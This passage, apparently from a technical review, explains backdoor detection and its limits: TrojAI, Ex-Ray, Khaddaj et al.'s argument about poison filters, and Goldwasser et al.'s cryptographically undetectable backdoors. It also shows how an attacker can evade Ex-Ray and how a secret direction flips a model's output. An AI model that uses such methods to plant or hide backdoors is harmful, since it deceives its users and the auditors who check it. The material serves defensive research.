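Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI. The testers tried to reduce the problem by making their models accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. Scores on these models may therefore be better than a company would get on ordinary detectors.

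The Purdue team's Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the images' labels. It then finds the neurons through which a reconstructed trigger changes the label. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. This improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and another method's by 17% to 41%.

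An attacker could exploit this rule by making the trigger act through ordinary features. In the invented stop-sign example, the sticker raises the same coordinate that real speed-limit signs raise, so Ex-Ray would probably classify the sticker as a natural feature.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that this difficulty is unavoidable without assumptions about the data. Suppose a training set contains many signs with a yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit". An attacker may have added them, or a city may put yellow stickers on its speed-limit signs. If both cases produce exactly the same training set, no poison filter can distinguish them from that set alone.

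This argument applies to attackers who control only data. It also extends to model inspection when training is honest, because the same data and training procedure produce the same distribution of finished models. It doesn't apply if the defender has relevant outside information, such as trusted photographs showing that the city uses no yellow stickers. Even when the argument applies, a defender may still find the sticker's effect and decide to remove it, whatever its origin.

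Every poison filter in the earlier sections relies on some assumption that is absent from the argument, such as latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues propose another, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding training examples with that feature affects predictions on other examples that have it. They derive a filter with theoretical guarantees under this assumption, but an attacker can try to violate the assumption with a weaker trigger.

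### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, the attacker controls training and delivers a finished model. The defender can use any test that runs in a reasonable time, but can't solve certain problems on which cryptography relies.

Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The altered model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part, and changes its output if so. A defender who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has almost no chance of finding a valid signature. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can examine the network, where the signature check might be visible.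 TrojAI's teams had the weights. Its testers left out backdoors built into the architecture because a buyer can compare the architecture with a published design.

The second construction remains undetectable even to a defender who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a model whose latent coordinates are random waves,

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big),$$

and in which training adjusts only the decision layer. Normally, the trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret direction $s$ and draws the vectors so that $g_i^\top s$ is always close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

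$$\phi(x+s)\approx-\phi(x).$$

If the decision layer computes $w^\top\phi(x)$ with no offset, its output changes sign too. A latent coordinate of 0.8 becomes about −0.8, and a "malware" score becomes a "benign" one of the same size.

This backdoor produces a large, consistent movement in latent space that anyone who knew $s$ could see immediately. But distinguishing the attacker's vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones would require solving a lattice problem that the proof assumes is hard. A poison filter would find nothing because the training data are clean.

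Neither result shows that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning data alone. The attacker has to alter the finished model in the first construction and the random numbers used to build the model in the second. The proof for the second construction also doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer.

If a company can't rule out a backdoor, it can try to repair the model anyway. Reese and colleagues say Goldwasser's work provides evidence that repair could be practical where perfect detection is not. TrojAI added rounds on repair in its final year. It scored each method by multiplying the proportion of attack success removed by the proportion of ordinary performance kept, so a perfect repair would score 1. On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best method scored 0.52.
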